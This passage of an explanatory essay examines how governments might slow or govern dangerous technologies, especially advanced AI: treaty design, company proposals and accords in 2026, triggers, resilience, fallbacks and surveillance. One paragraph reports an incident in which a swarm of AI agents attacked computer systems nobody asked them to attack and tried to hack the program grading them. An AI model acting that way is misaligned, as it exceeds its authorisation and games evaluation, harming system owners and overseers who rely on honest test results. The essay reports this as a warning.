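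Finke recommends combining these approaches. Development would stay limited for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Governments could then sign before agreeing on what counts as safe, but they would still have to settle that later, when some might be impatient to resume.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house them. Members would need to be free to resume their own work before that country overtook them, and builders have finished a leading AI data centre in as little as four months. This notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements.

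Finke gives a reason not to make the notice period much longer, but doesn't show that four months is enough to protect the members who stay. A government could quietly prepare a large training run, give notice and begin four months later. The two years' notice in the Washington Naval Treaty gave rivals time to build ships of their own. Better monitoring would make a longer notice period easier to accept, because members who could detect a rival's data centre early would have less need to leave quickly.

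A halt could also last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. The government meant it to last three months, but it became part of the decision to close every reactor.

### Why approving progress is harder than stopping it

Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting". Within one country, green-lighting could work like aircraft certification. A company would give a regulator evidence that its next model was safe, and the regulator would check the evidence and keep the company's secrets. American aviation officials certify aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete.

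Between rival countries, the same arrangement could give away the secrets it was supposed to protect. To judge an American model, an international body might need to know in detail how the developers made it. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, American officials would assume that the information would reach Beijing immediately. It might also reach secret projects elsewhere and help them do more with their hidden chips. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know only what the chips are doing, so they can learn much less about how models are made.

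Governments could agree on a halt before deciding how to approve further development, but Carlsmith objects that an imperfect halt may last only a few years, so the decision would soon become urgent. An international slowdown would need an approval process from the beginning, so it may be harder to design than a halt, even though governments would find it easier to accept. Fixed waiting periods would remove the need for approval, but waiting does not by itself make a model safe.

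Countries could avoid the secrecy problem by merging their projects or by letting one country enforce the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith worries most about these solutions, because whoever ran the single remaining project could gain unprecedented power. thedavidsj's *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes a similar point about strict control of the world's computing. A slowdown enforced that way might prevent uncontrolled AI but risk creating a government that nobody could remove.

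Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it will obey its owners, but it does not make the powers the treaty itself creates safe. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing more information and setting expiry dates for powers, though expiry dates would also make it easier for a halt to end too early.

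### What AI companies proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by September. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a cofounder of Google DeepMind.

In the letter, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not call for a halt or even an immediate slowdown. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no way to make them all slow down together.

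Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown, partly because of an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

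He also thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying them. Current models can do these things, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. By this argument, waiting has more option value now than in 2023, though less time is left.

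Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law restricts such cooperation. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction within nine hours.

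On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies that develop the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he also suggested that the government could block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

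The waiting period would slow development. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months, and each model can be used straight away to help develop the next. If all work stopped during a 90-day wait, the cycle would lengthen to about nine months, and the company would progress at two-thirds of its former speed. In practice it would slow down less than that, because its staff and older models would keep working. With the power to block training, a government could stop a company altogether.

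Anthropic has taken some steps to slow its own work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model for research into more capable ones. However, 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require.

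OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. *OpenAI's People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to VandeHei and Allen, companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Such a rule would slow companies while they gathered the proof and halt any that could not provide it. Its effect would depend on where the thresholds were and who judged the proof.

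### What governments have agreed to

The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump has also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage (*Open Magazine's AI's Brake War*).

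Some members of Congress want much more, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. But VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were still no new laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. In September they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control". An AI company could accept that phrase without changing what it does. The reporting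 channel is more useful because it could speed up the response to an accident and give officials practice in sharing information.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for a global pact to keep people in control of AI, which Hassabis endorsed.

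The White House accord and the Paris Call provide some of the testing and reporting that a slowdown would need, but neither requires companies to slow down.

### Would the rules mainly help big companies?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs that only large companies can absorb. Required tests costing $10 million, for example, would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue but might force a start-up to close.

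Governments could reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations, and Amodei's proposals concern the most advanced models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. As algorithms improve, models below any fixed threshold will also become more capable.

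Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei for a different reason. He agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly, but observes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slower pace. A rule that held every company in place would preserve that lead. This is a good reason for public officials to set the pace instead of the companies, but not an argument against slowing down.

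In September Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was just a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge. But a company that refuses to slow down much further alone may still be sincere, because it may be in a stag hunt, where each company would be willing to slow down if it trusted the others to do the same.

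### Would a slowdown let China catch up?

Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Finke puts that lead at about seven months. If American companies halted and Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in seven months. If American companies slowed to half speed instead, the lead would last 14 months, and they would make seven months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, they would gain seven extra months for safety work, but slowing down would spread that time over a longer period and let them study newer models as they went.

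The real figure could be larger if Chinese developers partly learn from American models, because they would then slow down too, or smaller if they have hidden some of their progress. Either way, the time companies can gain without China's cooperation is closer to months than to the decades Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

Amodei wants to extend the lead by continuing to restrict chip exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety. These aims may conflict. The restrictions give China a reason to negotiate, but they may also make Chinese officials suspect that a joint slowdown is meant to keep their country behind.

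The strongest reply to the fear of China is that racing is a poor way to avoid a disaster that would affect everyone. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival does so first, and 10% if neither rushes. With these figures, the two countries would probably be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also warns supporters of a slowdown not to dismiss the risk that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent dominance. Someone who fears that outcome nearly as much as extinction would need strong verification before agreeing to give up a lead.

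### What would people lose by waiting?

A delay would postpone any cures and other benefits that safe superintelligence could bring. Bostrom's calculation, which counts only people alive today, usually favours short delays. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Carlsmith replies to Bostrom that even if safe superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

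For humanity as a whole, he weighs the delay against the risk from other threats to its survival, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He puts that risk at roughly 0.1% a year, so a much smaller reduction in the risk from AI would justify a year's delay. Suppose the first year of a slowdown cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15%, and a later year cut it from 5% to 4.5%. The first year would be worthwhile on both measures, but the later one only for someone who also cared about future generations.

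Carlsmith thinks reductions of this size would be quite easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises advocates of a halt who would keep it in place until safety was close to proven, because the other dangers continue in the meantime. The comparison leaves out the possibility that AI itself will worsen those dangers during the delay, for example by helping more people design pathogens.

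### What if the danger is small?

Many critics, including some in the field, doubt that AI could cause human extinction at all. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, which means that most gave a lower figure. These figures are guesses about systems that nobody has built. The OpenAI incident also did little damage.

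Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than people accept from nuclear power or any other industry. That is true, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the chance is one in a million. The employees' letter makes a more modest request, for the tools to slow development. A doubter could still support this, because the tools would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one. But a doubter might worry that governments would use the tools just because they had them, as opponents of geoengineering research worry about its equipment.

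Smaller estimates of the danger also favour a short slowdown over a long halt. If the risk were 1%, a delay could reduce it by at most one percentage point. By Carlsmith's figures, eliminating that risk would justify waiting about 16 months for the sake of people alive today, or ten years for the sake of humanity's survival.

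## If development cannot be stopped, what can governments still do?

If governments fail to agree on even a short slowdown of a dangerous technology, they can still influence which inventions arrive first, who gets them, how much damage they do and how hard they are to give up. All the remedies below work better against harm that people notice in time than against harm that appears only when it is too late to react.

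| Option | What it changes | When it helps against late-appearing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | The order in which inventions arrive | If somebody foresees the harm, or the protection is general |
| Limits on access | The time before many people have the technology | If tests find the harm during the delay |
| Resilience | How much damage the harm does | If society can still recover |
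| Triggers agreed in advance | How quickly people respond | If the trigger is something that changes before the harm appears |
| Fallbacks | The cost of giving the technology up | If some people never came to depend on it |
| Surveillance and global governance | Who is able to misuse the technology | If somebody has already identified the danger |

### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom recommends better ways to spot disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. He also advises scientists to be cautious about speeding up tools such as DNA synthesis machines, which would make dangerous work easier.

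Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the protection against it in 14, and that each year in between carries a 5% chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster is

*1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%.*

Delaying the danger by two years reduces the chance of disaster to about 10%, and also bringing the protection forward by two years makes the two arrive at the same time. Halving the speed of all research would delay a disaster but make it more likely. The danger would arrive in year 20 and the protection in year 28, so the chance would rise to 34%. The policy therefore helps only if governments and funders can tell dangerous research from protective research.

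Covid vaccines are a good example of protective work done early. After outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS and MERS, researchers studied how to make a coronavirus vaccine. By 2017 they had found a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. When scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, Moderna and US government researchers designed a vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it in December. The earlier research made the gap between the virus and the vaccine much shorter.

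Those researchers knew which family of viruses to prepare for. When nobody has foreseen a harm, only general protection can help, such as monitoring for unfamiliar diseases or installing better air filters in public buildings.

It is often hard to tell protective work from dangerous work. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that, while trying to make a virus that would sterilise pest mice, they had accidentally made mousepox deadly even to many vaccinated mice. Other scientists worried that somebody could do the same to smallpox. Governments have also treated protective technology as dangerous. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. The government also opened a criminal investigation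 into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

AI safety research can have mixed effects too. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method of training AI on people's feedback, which makes models better at following instructions. The method also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which probably sped up the race.

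Even when everyone agrees that a technology is protective, companies may not develop enough of it. Nielsen explains that many kinds of safety are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of them. As one remedy, he considers taxing AI companies for the harm their products do to others, similar to a carbon tax. Officials could estimate the cost of harm that has already happened but would have to guess at future harm. The same products may also bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them.

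For some dangers, there is no protection that governments could develop faster. Bostrom accepts that differential development alone cannot solve cases where protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, or where the attacker will always have the advantage.

### Giving defenders a head start

When a technology can be used for both attack and defence, its developer can give it to defenders first. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its restricted model, Claude Mythos, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. In November it offered a newer version to approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations. Everyone else could use the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable.

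Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to defend themselves. The best models that anyone can download are also only months behind the most capable restricted ones, so defenders have only a short head start.

Defenders can also waste a head start. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting. A month later, hackers published the agency's attack tool. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Many organisations had still not installed Microsoft's fix.

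Developers can also release a technology in stages. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, a program that wrote text, so it released progressively larger versions over nine months. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model about three months before OpenAI did. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay probably prevented little harm, and it could not have lasted much longer.

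Limits on access can fail suddenly if somebody copies the technology, and nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request in 2023, and that someone leaked it online a week later.

Staged release helps against slow harms only if each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear. In the earlier example, a product's users fall ill after ten years. To discover the illness before wider release, a government would have had to limit the product to its first 1,000 users for a decade. Few companies or customers would accept that wait without evidence of harm.

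### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the DNA of known dangerous germs and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks limit access to dangerous DNA while letting almost all other research continue.

Tests of the screening have given mixed results. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the software makers updated their programs, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

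A 97% detection rate protects well against someone who makes one attempt. But someone who could submit 23 different designs, each with an independent 3% chance of getting through, would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one through. Suppliers could prevent this by telling one another about suspicious orders, because they would then probably catch the customer after the first few refusals.

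Screening also has to keep up with what biologists can design. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that advances in DNA synthesis strain rules based on particular sequences or organisms, because new designs may not match anything on a list. Regulators could instead consider what a design does and how people intend to use it. That would catch more unfamiliar dangers, but it requires more judgement than comparing an order with a list. Screening cannot prevent a harm that neither the customer nor the supplier has foreseen.

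### Why limits on access are temporary

The cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computing for the same money and better algorithms needed less computing.

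For image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same performance about every nine months, while the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, would then cost about $8 million after two years and $600,000 after four. Language models may improve at a different rate, but any steady fall in cost eventually lets small groups afford to train a model with dangerous abilities.

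Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same progress also has a performance effect, because a company that keeps spending $100 million gets a better model each year. The largest developers therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and they still have better models when others gain the same ability. They can use the time in between to warn governments and build defences.

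In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes between rules for the most advanced models at any moment and rules for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make a dangerous virus. Governments can watch the huge data centres that the most advanced models keep requiring. But a fixed ability may need a data centre when it first appears and only a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. She compares the shrinking need for computing power to a world where bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

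A limit on access then prevents harm only if

*time needed to prepare < time before the ability spreads.*

Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting before they let people download new models, and by testing models early so that preparations can begin sooner. Toner suggests that defenders use the time to improve security at power companies, put the best AI into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. If a dangerous ability will spread in 18 months and hospitals need three years to replace their old computers, a six-month delay gives them only two years. That would be just enough if a programme also cut the replacement time to two years.

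The argument assumes that defenders can use better models effectively. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in some fields, especially biology. A better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped to design. Dangerous abilities may also first appear in small, specialised models. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3.

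Toner also doubts that preparation would be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several new dangers arrived at once. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Society has long experience with criminals who get better tools, but none with machines more capable than people.

### Resilience

Resilience is a society's ability to limit and recover from harm that it failed to prevent. Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to build it after an AI system has become available: make harmful uses harder or more costly, reduce the chance that they succeed, and limit the damage when they do. For example, a company facing criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails could hide its employees' contact details, train employees to recognise the emails and let only a few people see its most sensitive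 files. It could also plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief would not know which to believe.

Together, these measures can greatly reduce the damage even if each is imperfect. Suppose criminals plan 1,000 attacks that would each do $10 million of damage, or $10 billion in all. If they abandon half of the attacks, defences stop 80% of the rest, and quick repairs halve the damage from the 100 that succeed, the total damage falls by 95%, to $500 million, without any restrictions on the technology.

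Bernardi and colleagues mention an older example, road safety. Britain did not ban cars, but pedestrian deaths on its roads fell from about 3,000 a year in the mid-1960s to about 400 today. Speed limits, crossings, safer vehicles and public campaigns all helped, though people also walk less than they did. The improvement took decades, and it was possible because each death was visible and the survivors could change the rules.

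Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should invest in resilience before they consider extraordinary controls on AI. They describe a control as more extraordinary if it acts on expected harms rather than proven ones, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They argue that stopping the spread of AI would require ever stricter controls of this kind, because building AI doesn't require a scarce material like enriched uranium. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the controls ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

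Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, free programs have found software flaws much faster than people can. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. By 2023, Google's free testing service had helped find more than 10,000 security flaws in widely used software. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful. In the early years of the internet, attackers had a large advantage, and teenagers could bring down major websites.

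Their comparison with uranium is too simple because advanced chips are also scarce, although limiting chips does little to stop people using models that already exist. A more serious objection is that some harms leave nobody able to recover. If a single success in the example of 1,000 attacks would destroy civilization, reducing the successes from 1,000 to 100 would achieve nothing. Bernardi and colleagues recognise a milder version of this problem, warning that some damage could become permanent if nobody stops it early enough.

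The right balance between prevention and resilience therefore depends on the harm. Resilience is a good main defence against fraud, most cyberattacks and many diseases, but a poor substitute for prevention when a single failure could be irreversible, as it might be with mirror bacteria or an AI system that nobody could switch off.

Resilience also has a political advantage over a worldwide ban. A hospital that improves its security is safer whether or not other hospitals do the same, and a country can stockpile masks without persuading its rivals. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this work. It requires money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. A government that was too slow or divided to prevent a technology may also fail to prepare for it.

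### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can agree in advance on a trigger, a measurable event that commits someone to act. This can shorten the delay before a response, because people decide what counts as dangerous before they have money or pride at stake.

American stock exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, as investors panicked about Covid. Economists disagree about how much these breaks calm the market, but the exchanges did what they had promised. Everyone could see the index, the break applied to every trader, and it ended automatically.

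AI companies have found this much harder. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, set out levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company also committed to pause development if it could not meet them. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic training to make biological weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards. The policy had changed the company's behaviour but had not yet required it to pause development.

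Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026 and replaced it with more flexible responses. Semafor reported that an executive saw little sense in such commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the company supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Like a player in a stag hunt, the company would cooperate only if others did, so a pause would depend on what rivals agreed to as well as on the danger.

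The revised policy kept a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

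METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

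Anthropic did not halt development. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to pause, which left it free to continue after meeting the threshold. At the end of November, Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. The delay shows some restraint, but much less than the original policy promised for a danger the company could not control.

The episode illustrates how hard it is to apply a threshold to a quantity that is difficult to measure. In a separate 11-week assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on which tests METR included and how it analysed them. If a threshold were set almost anywhere in that range,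 both those who wanted to continue and those who wanted to stop could defend an estimate that supported their position.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes the trigger depend on trust in METR and Anthropic.

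Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to cross this threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as saying that its central plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. To make the trigger reliable, a government would need to apply the rule to every leading developer, state what each must do once it applies, and let someone outside the company take the measurement.

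A trigger also has to come early enough. If an AI's ability doubles every six months, and measuring it and responding takes three months, the trigger must be set at no more than about 71% of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every three months instead, the trigger must be set at no more than 50%. When harm appears late, the trigger has to be an early sign, such as lead in the blood, because waiting for illness or damage would take too long. Governments can choose such a sign only if somebody has foreseen the harm.

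### Keeping fallbacks

A fallback is a way to do without a technology if it fails or proves dangerous. It reduces entrenchment by making the technology easier to give up. Governments are then also more willing to act on an uncertain warning.

In 1970, about 85% of maize in the United States came from seed with a genetic trait that saved seed companies from having to remove the plants' pollen-bearing tassels by hand. A new strain of leaf fungus attacked plants with that trait and destroyed about 15% of the national crop. The weakness became obvious only when nearly all farmers had the same kind of seed. The harm was reversible because breeders had kept ordinary seed and companies could still remove tassels by hand. Within about two years, the companies had largely gone back to both.

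Power companies in Ukraine had a similar advantage in December 2015, when hackers took over their computers and cut off about 230,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours, faster than they could have with a fully automatic system. Bernardi and colleagues recommend other fallbacks for attacks on infrastructure, including backup power for hospitals and regular practice in restarting a power grid.

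Competing companies tend to drop fallbacks, because maintaining an old system costs money every year and they may never need it. Governments can treat that cost as insurance. If a technology has a 1% chance of failing in any year, a fallback that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile if it would save more than $100 billion in a failure. A fallback also needs people who can run it. Manuals are of limited use once everyone who has run the old system has retired, so workers need to practise with it regularly. For AI, this would mean keeping enough people who can run power grids, diagnose patients and write software without it.

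Fallbacks are one of the few remedies that can help against a harm that nobody foresaw and that takes a long time to appear. If some regions or professions continue without the technology, they escape at least part of the harm. They also give researchers an unexposed comparison group, which they lacked for leaded petrol, so somebody may notice the harm sooner. But a fallback doesn't protect people from a technology that keeps spreading after they stop using it.

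### Surveillance and world government

The remedies so far would not address some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom imagines. If anyone could destroy a city with household materials, there would be nothing to restrict and too little time to recover. For such cases he considers two much stronger measures: governments that can watch everyone closely enough to stop almost any attack before it happens, and a global authority that can make every country comply.

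To illustrate the first measure, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate images, and other officials watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that it would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

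The system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught 99.9% of them, eight would remain, and in the worst cases one would be enough to cause mass destruction. If it also wrongly accused 0.1% of everyone else, it would accuse eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, people might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To meet that ratio, the system would have to cut its rate of false accusations to 0.01%.

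Real surveillance has been much less effective. After 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of a huge number of Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference. This is only weak evidence about whether a panopticon would catch attackers, because phone records reveal far less than constant video would. There is better evidence that people with access to private information will sometimes abuse it, since the agency has admitted that some employees used its spying powers on partners or former partners.

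Surveillance at home doesn't stop governments themselves from building dangerous technologies, so Bostrom adds strong global governance. The closest real example is the inspection of Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere, and they dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme and destroyed most of its chemical weapons. But Iraq accepted the inspectors only after losing a war, and obstructed their work until they left in 1998. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely because it wrongly believed that Iraq still had banned weapons. Even these unusually strong inspections had not created enough trust to prevent a war, and imposing them on a great power would risk a much larger war.

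Constant surveillance would also restrict the liberty of billions of people who had done nothing wrong. Bostrom acknowledges that people who knew they were always being recorded might become more cautious and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives would have nowhere to hide. A government could also use the system to find its critics. Even if the system was first used only to look for bombs, a later leader could use it to look for protesters.

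The gravest objection to using a world government to prevent one irreversible disaster is that it could cause another, because it might become a tyranny that nobody could remove. If it had a 0.5% chance each year of falling under a dictator's control, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 39%. People have escaped national dictatorships by fleeing abroad, getting help from other countries or waiting for the regime to lose a war. Under a world dictatorship there would be no other countries, and total surveillance would make rebellion very difficult.

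Bostrom argues that the benefits are a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he does not say that they outweigh these dangers, and he accepts that other reasons may be stronger. He also warns against waiting for an emergency, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

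Among other safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might be less dangerous than one that frightened governments built in a crisis. Both points are reasonable, but the safeguards would have to stay in place through every change of government for as long as the danger lasted. Anyone who thinks civilization-ending inventions are unlikely has good reason to reject the whole proposal.

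Governments can use some of the same methods on a much smaller scale. Bostrom suggests starting with the fields where the worst inventions seem most likely, for example by tracking key materials and equipment in biology, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. Such measures affect thousands of people rather than billions. They would miss an attacker who worked outside those laboratories, but would also be far less useful to a dictator.

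Even total surveillance would not protect people from a harm nobody had recognised. In the 1940s, a world government with a camera in every surgery could have watched doctors prescribe DES to pregnant women and seen no reason to stop them.
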